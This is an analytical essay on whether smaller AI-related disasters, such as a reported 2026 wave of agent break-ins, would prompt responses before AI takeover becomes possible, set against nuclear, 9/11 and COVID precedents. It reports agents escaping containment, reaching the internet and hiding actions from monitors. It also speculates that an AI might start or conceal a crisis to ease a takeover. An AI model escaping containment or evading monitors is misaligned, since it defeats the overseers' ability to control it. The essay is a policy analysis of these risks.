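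Three Mile Island's effect on reactor building is harder to determine. The US regulator approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012, but orders had already collapsed after 1974 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) found that Three Mile Island had no lasting effect on construction starts worldwide, while Chernobyl did.

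In the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction they were supposed to stop. Soviet engineers had seen this effect in Lithuania in 1983. The first international account of the accident still put most of the blame on the operators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers did not correct it until 1992.

The quickest international response to the Chernobyl accident addressed the Soviet Union's silence in the first days rather than the accident itself. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. Engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, but the last one at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Italy, which had no such reactors, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants.

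#### A fire in a spacecraft

The Apollo 1 fire is the standard example of a failure that engineers could diagnose and repair, although NASA's review board never identified the spark with certainty. The board did find the conditions that had made a spark deadly: pure oxygen under pressure, a cabin full of flammable material, exposed wiring, and a hatch that the crew could not open in time. NASA changed all of these, and the next Apollo crew flew 21 months after the fire.

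This weakens the contrast that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with AI, because a company might also make failures less deadly without knowing exactly what causes them, for example by containing agents more tightly. But a capable agent might look for ways around its containment, a problem that engineers redesigning a hatch don't face.

#### 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September produced the fastest legal response of these cases. Forty-five days later, President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Much of the drafting was already done because the Justice Department had wanted several of those powers for years. Another law in November put airport screening under federal control, which did address how the hijackers had got aboard.

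Alarm after the September 11 attacks gave the US government a great deal of freedom to act, and it used some of that freedom to invade Iraq, which had not attacked it. The case for the invasion rested partly on the argument that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The commission reported in 2004 that a central failure had been poor sharing of intelligence between agencies. Congress passed the main reform in December of that year, 39 months after the attacks and after the invasion of Iraq.

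#### COVID-19

The response to COVID-19 was very fast, but preparation for the next pandemic was much slower. American regulators authorised a vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the organisation called COVID-19 a pandemic, and left the rules on sharing pathogen samples for a later annex.

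In its policy on dangerous research, the American government responded faster to laboratory accidents that made nobody ill than to a pandemic that killed millions. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and other pathogens. Within months, the government paused funding for experiments that might make some viruses more dangerous, and it kept the pause for three years. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, the government took until May 2024 to issue a stricter policy. The day before that policy was due to take effect in 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

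The responses to the 2014 laboratory failures and to COVID-19 probably differed because the cause was clear only in 2014. The WHO's advisers on the origin of COVID-19 concluded in June 2025 that the evidence leaned towards an animal source, but that China had not shared the data needed to rule out a laboratory accident. People drew different lessons from the pandemic depending on which source they believed.

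| Case | Quick change | Slow change | Did it fit the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Industry inspections, 9 months | Redesigned control rooms, several years | Mostly |
| Chernobyl | Notification convention, 5 months | Correct public account of the design, 6 years | Partly; some countries closed unrelated reactors |
| Apollo 1 | Redesigned spacecraft, 21 months | – | Yes |
| 11 September | Patriot Act, 45 days | Intelligence reform, 39 months | Partly; the war in Iraq did not |
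| COVID-19 | Vaccine, 11 months | Pandemic agreement, 62 months | Yes for the disease; still disputed for research |

These cases are famous, so they are weak evidence about the many near misses that produced no response. Two of those near misses, the 1977 valve failure in Ohio and the 1983 discovery in Lithuania, were each followed by a disaster involving the same fault.

### What followed the break-ins of 2026

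#### The companies

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice. For two weeks in August, it paused the trial-and-reward training that prepares its latest models for release, and according to its *Path to Astra* it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company halted training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked.

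OpenAI spent part of the 11 days having teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws they used and found no easy way for them to escape undetected by its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

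Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Development continued, and before the end of the year the UK's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only the other two proposals would slow any company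 down, and no company can carry them out alone.

#### Washington

The most prominent American response was the accord that six technology executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed with Trump on 29 September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and objects to anything that might hinder the industry, because he regards AI as crucial to global competition and the stock market.

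On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The agencies are the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, and CISA, which defends civilian networks. Their document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which an executive order tells agencies to write in place of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

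In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a "control incident" is one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set. Much of the advice fits what went wrong in July:

- use computing environments once and then discard them, and close unintended channels between agents, such as the shared service on which OpenAI's agents left messages;
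- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up;
- create a way for outsiders to report an incident, which would have helped Hugging Face when it did not know whose agents had attacked it;
- check that containment works before restarting.

The item closest to takeover is a warning to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. The definition leaves out misuse, because an agent that follows a criminal's orders is acting on instructions, so the FBI's cases of hackers using ARTEX would not count.

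Companies can ignore all ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, even sharing details of control incidents with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, although existing legal duties to report cyberattacks still apply. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims of such incidents dangerously exposed. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the guidance does mainly address the organisations that run the agents. One of its practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but victims cannot enforce it.

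The agencies took only three months from Hugging Face's announcement, which is fast for a joint federal document. But as with the Patriot Act, officials had already begun the work, which ExecutiveGov traces to a White House plan of July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026.

By early December, Congress had considered many bills but passed no law on the safety of advanced models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal of 23 July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. At the end of September, Senator Josh Hawley argued for making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

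Some senators were moved by a resignation rather than by any of the break-ins. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm. A resignation is weak evidence about what AI systems would do, since the public already knew that some researchers were frightened, but this one gave the senators a person and a story to respond to.

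In November voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The reaction was large, but the poll combined AI with data centres, and someone who objects to a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view about takeover. Trump will still be president, and AP found no consensus on which proposals could become law. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether federal rules should override the AI rules that several states have been passing.

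#### The fast response went to something else

The US government did impose binding rules on AI within weeks that autumn, for an unrelated reason. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October that American officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a company accused of helping to send restricted chips to China.

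On 16 November, 18 days after the article, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. A week later it blacklisted seven Asian companies. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding more chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

The Hugging Face attack led to voluntary guidance for companies, while a spy scandal led to binding chip controls. This seems to be because chip controls already had drafted bills, a familiar enemy and support in both parties. Measures against takeover risk had few of these advantages.

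#### China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said its aims include sharing good practice in testing models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, the channel is useful because a government that knows about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

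Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

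Such a promise could matter if AI systems ever came close to launching weapons on their own. But it would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship, because people took part in every step of that mistake.

#### Binding or voluntary, and against what

| Measure in 2026 | Force | Aimed mainly at |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Voluntary | Containing agents |
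| Anthropic's pauses | Voluntary | Containing agents |
| Amodei's call to slow down | Voluntary, mostly dependent on others | Loss of control, among other dangers |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | Company controls and audits |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October | Voluntary | Containing agents |
| US–China talks | Political promise | Misunderstandings and military use |
| Chip rule and blacklisting, November | Binding | China's access to computing power |
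| Bills on shutdown powers, liability and audits | Not law by early December | Emergencies, damage to others, and oversight of developers |

None of the new federal rules in the table requires companies to do anything about takeover. Containment does help, since an AI that can't leave its test environment will struggle to take over. But a company can contain its current agents well without learning whether they would seek power, and the next models may be harder to contain.

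### Why a warning may not slow a race

This record may mean that companies and governments did not take the warning seriously, or that they did but had reasons to carry on anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the second possibility as a game.

Two rivals are each deciding whether to be first to deploy AGI, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Tan uses these quantities:

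- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- S is the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second.
- I is the cost of deploying first.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each rival.

The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both because a disaster on this scale would hit them equally whoever caused it, so it cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

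Suppose that deploying first costs 10 and has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, in which case the leader wins the whole prize and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, because the follower faces the same risk of catastrophe. If each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deploying is worth its risk to the leader only when the prize exceeds 37.5, and to the two sides together only when it exceeds 62.5.

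Now let a frightening accident convince both rivals that the true cost of a catastrophe is 200:

| Value of AGI above which… | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| leading is better than no AGI at all, for the leader | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| deployment is worth it for both rivals together | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Suppose an AGI is worth 30. Before the accident, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. Afterwards they expect to lose 26 and 40, but leading is still better by 14. The accident has widened what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range in which rivals deploy although each expects a loss.

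The incentive to race is stronger if each side thinks the other is careless. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 75%. Deploying first then has the added benefit of preventing the rival's more dangerous launch, and this benefit grows with D. When D is 100, the value an AGI must have to justify deploying it falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When D is 200, it falls to zero, so even an AGI worth almost nothing would justify going first. In this version, the warning speeds up the race, and the most worried side has the strongest reason to hurry.

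#### Where the model could be wrong

Tan treats a warning as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. But a real incident might also show that a catastrophe is more likely, which lowers π, the estimated chance of safety, and π does not cancel out. If both rivals cut their estimate from 80% to 50%, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. For the AGI worth 30, the race stops once the estimate falls below one in three. The prize is probably far larger than the cost of deployment, however, so the estimate would have to fall much further. If the prize were 300 times the cost, the race would stop only once the estimate fell below about 0.3%.

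The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is doubtful for today's market, where several companies sell AI models of similar ability. If the winner gets only half (S = 0.5), the threshold becomes infinite and neither side has any reason to hurry. Tan is writing about a future system that would give its owner military and economic dominance. Nobody knows whether such a system is coming, but the model's logic applies as long as rivals believe it is.

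The most important assumption is that if one side waits, the other will deploy anyway. Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the same contest for RAND in 2025 and reached a more hopeful result. In their game neither side has started racing, so a player who races creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If that danger is larger than the advantage of being first, restraint by both sides is stable. Tan replies that the race is already under way. The two models differ on whether one side's restraint could change what the other does, which is a question about trust and inspection that can't be settled mathematically.

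#### The model and the 2026 record

Trump's reasoning in 2026 is close to Tan's. He could oppose limits without denying that AI was dangerous by pointing to the competition with China. Amodei's call also fits this reasoning, since two of his three proposals require rivals to slow down too.

The companies' pauses are weak evidence for or against Tan's model. Nobody forced OpenAI to stop training, which seems to count against the model. But the consequences of the break-ins fell mostly on the company responsible. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and California is suing it. Tan's model allows for restraint in that case, because a loss that only the leader suffers doesn't cancel. The pauses also lasted days or weeks, affected training rather than a final launch, and ended when the companies judged that containment was good enough.

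The chip controls change the race more than any other measure. A leader who knows that its rival can't deploy for years can wait without being overtaken, and Tan expects reliable monitoring to have this calming effect. But monitoring could also reveal that one side is about to win, and the other might then rush out an unsafe system. American companies are also under no obligation to use any time they gain to improve safety.

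Tan thinks a warning works only if it leads people to change the payoffs. One of the two ways he suggests is private liability, in which a company would forfeit money set aside in advance if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to equal 2D, or 200 in the first example, to match the interests of both rivals, and no company or state could pay that for a global catastrophe. Smaller penalties would still raise the threshold. Hawley's proposal also makes the company liable, but only after an attack has caused damage.

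The other option is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need 40% of the value, or about 44% if the catastrophe costs 200. None of the leading proposals AP lists for the new Congress, such as safety standards, incident reporting and independent evaluation, would share the prize.

### How long a law takes

Even a government that wants to act may be too slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before passing the act. It came into force in August 2024, and those rules began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal. Some duties for high-risk uses will apply only from the end of 2027.

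Whether that is too slow depends on the gap between a smaller disaster and takeover. In the invented example with eight capabilities, this gap averaged 2.2 years. The table uses the same example to show how often a response would arrive before takeover becomes possible, assuming the disaster strikes as soon as it can and the response works perfectly. In the last column, all eight capabilities arrive within one year, as might happen if AI sped up its own development.

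| A response as slow as… | Time | In time, capabilities spread over 10 years | In time, spread over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Patriot Act | 45 days | 73% | 55% |
| the federal practices on control incidents | 3 months | 71% | 38% |
| the Apollo redesign | 21 months | 48% | 0% |
| American intelligence reform | 39 months | 30% | 0% |
| the EU's AI Act | 51 months | 20% | 0% |
| the pandemic agreement | 62 months | 13% | 0% |

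No response succeeds in more than 75% of cases, because in a quarter of cases the disaster and takeover become possible on the same day. The figures are optimistic in assuming that the disaster happens promptly and the remedy works perfectly. They would be higher if the disaster needed lower levels of capability than takeover, as it usually would.

The quick responses in the table were largely prepared beforehand, or needed only one organisation to carry them out. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for preparing in advance in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "off switch" now, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring of computing power that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together when they decide to. They think even people who doubt that AI will seek power should want one, because it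 would also help against terrorism and instability between states.

Barnett and Scher concede that an off switch would be hard to build, and it would give whoever controlled it great power over a technology that everyone uses. They rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, the same as for leaving the industry mostly alone. It would also need the kind of monitoring that Tan expects to set off a last-minute race, unless the rivals had first agreed to share the gains.

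The American shutdown bill of July would cover a company's model in an emergency, but an order to one company would not affect freely downloadable models that other people already run on their own computers.

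## When the smaller disaster does lasting damage

A smaller disaster would matter even if people learned nothing from it, because it would kill people and could leave the survivors less able to prevent a later takeover.

### A likely disaster against a total one

Suppose there is a 20% chance this century that someone releases an engineered disease that kills 100 million people, and a 0.1% chance that an AI takes over and kills everyone. The typical sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The other numbers are invented. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 20 million expected deaths from the disease and 8 million from the takeover. Anyone who counts only people alive today should rank the disease as the greater risk.

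But a takeover that killed everyone would also prevent all later births. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 100 billion more people would be born in less than 800 years. If each of them counts as much as a living person, the expected loss from takeover rises to 108 million lives, more than five times the loss from the disease. The two losses are equal if a future person counts 12% as much as a living one. This comparison assumes that the population recovers from the disease within a few generations, so that the disease does little harm to later generations.

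| Chance of a takeover that kills everyone | Expected deaths among the living | Weight of a future person at which takeover ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8 million | 192% of a living person |
| 0.1% (typical sceptic) | 8 million | 12% |
| 0.25% | 20 million | any weight at all |
| 21% (typical worried participant) | 1.7 billion | takeover is first even at zero |

The weight given to future generations therefore decides the ranking only for people who think takeover is very unlikely. Two people with the same values can disagree about priorities if their estimates fall on either side of the 0.25% line. For the sceptic, the break-even weight falls from 12% to 0.12% if ten trillion people are still to come instead of 100 billion.

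A takeover that left most people alive would need a different comparison, because a death count can't measure how bad it is for humanity to lose control of its future. The disease is a terrible prospect wherever it ranks, since its expected toll of 20 million lives is higher than the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, not based on any record of similar events, and often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that how bad people consider extinction depends on their moral views, and that treating it as infinitely bad leads to absurd results. They want governments to prefer policies that people with very different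 values could accept and that would still help if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements showed that it was not. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads, disputes that speculative risks can be separated from other risks. The asteroid example seems to support the reply. Astronomers took the 2% seriously enough to keep measuring, and if they had found that the asteroid would hit, nobody would have called the danger speculative.

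The table supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because its result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. But a government still has to divide its limited budget, and refusing to multiply by an unknown probability doesn't help it decide how.

Someone who cares mostly about the distant future still has a reason to worry about the disease. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the existential risk from a catastrophe by multiplying the chance that it happens by the chance that humanity then fails to recover. If one such disease in 200 led to permanent ruin, the 20% chance of the disease would carry a 0.1% existential risk, as much as the sceptic's whole estimate for AI. One in 200 may be too high for a disease that leaves 99% of people alive. But humanity could fail to recover by losing control to AI systems while governments and companies were still in disarray.

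### How a crisis can make takeover easier

A disaster can weaken the people and institutions an AI would have to beat, which lowers the levels of ability a takeover requires. In the example below, an AI is good enough at hacking but falls short in persuasion and concealment, so by the weakest-link argument it can't take over. A crisis then cuts every requirement by a fifth.

| Capability | Required before | AI's level | Required after |
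|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Concealment | 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The AI now clears all three, although its own abilities have not changed. A severe pandemic could plausibly have this effect. Security staff would be ill or overworked and install fewer updates. Frightened people who no longer trusted their government might accept help from whoever offered it. Large, unusual purchases would attract less attention because many other people would be making them too.

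How much damage a crisis must do to make takeover possible depends on the AI's widest remaining gap, which here is persuasion. The AI's persuasion level is 5 and takeover requires 6, so the crisis would have to cut that requirement by at least one-sixth. Cutting every requirement by 10% would not be enough, because persuasion would still require 5.4. Destroying network security alone would not help this AI either, because the persuasion requirement would stay the same.

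Institutions also recover. If the requirements for takeover returned to their old level at a steady rate over four years and the AI did not improve, it could take over only during the first eight months. But if the AI was improving steadily and would have met the old requirements after four years anyway, it would stay above the rising requirements until the two met at the end of the fourth year. It could take over at any time during the recovery, so the crisis would have brought the danger forward by four years.

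There is some evidence that one emergency reduces the capacity to deal with other problems. In 2019, 86% of the world's infants received the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the World Health Organization and UNICEF, the figure fell to 81% in 2021, as COVID-19 took up staff and money, and had only recovered to 84% by 2023. AI development continued during the pandemic, and OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model, in May 2020. A much deadlier pandemic might slow AI companies too, because they depend on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. Whether it brought takeover closer would then depend on whether it did more harm to the companies or to those who might restrain them.

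#### Many AIs at once

A war or a general breakdown of order would also change the incentives of many AIs at once, which could set off the uncoordinated power-seeking that Carlsmith describes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Each AI might see that nobody was watching, or that it would lose out by doing nothing.

Suppose there are ten powerful AIs, and people lose control if at least five of them seek power in the same month. In normal times, each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given month, independently of the others, so the chance that five or more do is less than one in a million. If a war raises each AI's chance to 30%, the chance of five or more rises to 15%. A fifteenfold increase in each AI's chance therefore makes losing control about 200,000 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but when losing control requires several AIs to seek power at once, a change in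 each AI's chance can have a much larger effect on the overall risk.

Carlsmith's case requires only a crisis that someone else has caused. An AI waiting for better odds of taking over might also find it worthwhile to start a crisis, or to keep quiet about one it saw coming, if the benefit outweighed the risk that investigators would trace the crisis back to it and shut it down.

### Damage that adds up

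Smaller disasters could also lead to a permanent loss without a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the "decisive" risk that most writers have in mind, a single overwhelming event caused by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many lesser disruptions from different AI systems weaken economies, governments and public trust over time, until a modest shock starts a collapse from which the world can't recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence, discusses this alongside Bostrom's 2002 suggestion that slow erosion could be an existential risk, and that it could matter for policy early on because near-term choices might fix the direction.

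Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative risk with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents:

- The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable.
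- Riots follow, and people who have learned to distrust everything they see ignore official instructions.
- Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response.
- Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

No AI in this story tries to take over. The attack resembles the cyberattacks that need only a few dangerous capabilities, and it does so much damage because of the state the world is in at the time.

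Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region spreads to all of them, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection explains how far a collapse would reach, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019, and vaccines travelled through the same connections that had spread the virus.

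Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do for banks. But she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and she calls for simulations and historical data to test the idea. Her account of how things could go wrong is coherent, but so far there is little evidence about how likely it is.

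*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a shorter route from a limited disaster to near-extinction. In one of its fictional scenarios, rival states program their red lines into fleets of drones to look tough in negotiations. Each small violation triggers an automatic counterattack that crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop the war look weak. The war kills almost everyone. The paper presents this scenario as a possibility to avoid and gives no probability for it.

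#### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Whether damage accumulates depends on what happens between shocks. Suppose again that the persuasion requirement is 6 and the AI stays at 5, and that each shock lowers the requirement by 5%.

| After each shock, people… | Requirement after ten shocks and repairs | When the AI first clears it |
|---|---|---|
| repair nothing | 3.6 | fourth shock |
| repair half the damage | 4.7 | seventh shock |
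| repair all of it | 6.0 | never |
| rebuild 2% stronger than before | 7.3 | never |

A partial repair only postpones the problem, and it can be hard to recognise as partial because it often does remove the fault that everybody saw. When OpenAI repaired its shared service in early July 2026, it did not change the impossible tasks or the training that had rewarded copied answers, and within a week agents were inside Hugging Face.

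A repair of this kind can even lower the requirements for a takeover if it restores unwarranted confidence in the system, because staff who believe they have solved a problem check less and delegate more. The response to a large cyberattack could have a similar effect if it put AI systems in charge of defending networks. That would make later criminal attacks harder, but it would also give those AIs much of the access that a takeover requires.

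### Why smaller shocks might make the world safer

The last row of the table is the opposing case, and it has considerable historical support. In Britain, pedestrian casualties and the number of smokers both rose for decades and then fell as society adapted. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses these examples to argue that people can reduce the harm from a technology without restricting the technology. Adaptation happens partly by itself, as when pedestrians become more careful, but usually needs deliberate measures such as speed limits.

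Their framework follows a harmful use of AI through a chain. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation covers the last three links. For a cyberattack on infrastructure, it might look like this:

- Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers.
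- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for example through AI tools that protect networks.
- Remedy limits the consequences, for example through spare capacity in the grid and plans for rapid repair.

Defence raises the requirement levels, and remedy shortens the time for which a crisis lowers them. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting in this way. They think it will become more important because restrictions on AI will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

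Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience the centre of their policy. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, because a single leak could defeat it. Resilience instead spreads defences across many institutions. Much of what they recommend, including early warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also favour releasing models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

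Their view of accumulated harm is close to Kasirzadeh's, but they reach a different conclusion. They expect job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press to matter more than takeover, but think such harms are "unlikely to be existential". They also doubt that a dangerous system would ever get far enough to exploit a crisis. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole when sent to buy paperclips, people would stop using it long before they gave it more responsibility.

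The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and improving how they distributed fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if society adapted to these tools, it can probably adapt to AI that finds flaws too.

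Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this will happen smoothly. The worms gave attackers a large advantage for a while, and they think government help could have reduced the harm. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are still poorly defended. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience, because that requires new laws and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can restrict a few companies with a single order.

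#### Where the resilience argument is weaker

Computer security improved over decades, but sometimes not between one attack and the next. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across Britain by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Six weeks later NotPetya exploited the same flaw, among other methods, and many computers still had not been updated. Whether a shock leads to better defenses therefore depends as much on the time before the next one as on the willingness to learn from it.

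The speed of AI progress is therefore very important to the disagreement. AI Futures Project disputes that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If society takes years to adapt, it will gain little from a lesson it has only months to apply. Chan and colleagues add that the order of events could make things worse, for instance if models with dangerous biological abilities arrive before safeguards against their misuse.

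Worms and cars also differ from a misaligned AI because neither adapts to better defences. The idea that a system must prove itself before anyone trusts it with important decisions fits ordinary deployment better than it fits the break-ins of 2026, in which agents still in testing or training took access that nobody had granted them.

Still, the resilience argument is strong where a defence protects against both dangers. Updated networks and staff who read security alerts hinder both criminals and misaligned AIs. Vaccine stockpiles would help indirectly, by keeping a pandemic from exhausting the people who could stop a misaligned AI. Open release of powerful models is much more doubtful, because it helps defenders against criminals but makes it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

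### What would show which effect is stronger

Nobody has good data on this yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested, and the balance between attack and defence uncertain. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a method for measuring a society's resilience to AI, which begins by defining the outcome of interest and then identifies the capacities that should influence it. It also notes a tension between two meanings of resilience, returning to a previous state and changing. A hospital that restored its old, vulnerable network within a day would be resilient only in the first sense.

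Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **The cost of attack with a fixed attacker.** Most tests hold the network constant and try newer models on it, which measures the AI's ability. Testers could instead keep one old model and one budget, and try them each year on copies of typical hospital or utility networks. If the old model succeeded less often after a major attack than before it, the requirement would have risen.
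- **Repeated incidents of the same type.** The time to detect an intrusion, the time to restore service and the loss per incident should fall from one case to the next if people are learning. Reports would have to cover failed attacks and minor ones.
- **Neglected work during a crisis.** Childhood vaccination is one example. For AI, a useful measure would be how many safety tests and inspections regulators and companies postponed during an unrelated emergency, and whether they caught up.
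- **Authority handed to AI afterwards.** If each crisis left AI systems with more power to act without approval, defences against criminals could improve while takeover became easier.

Whether a series of attacks leaves its targets stronger or weaker will probably depend on the sector. Banks lose money from every intrusion, have large security budgets and face regulators who can punish them, so they may well emerge stronger. A small water utility has few of those advantages, and each attack might leave it weaker.
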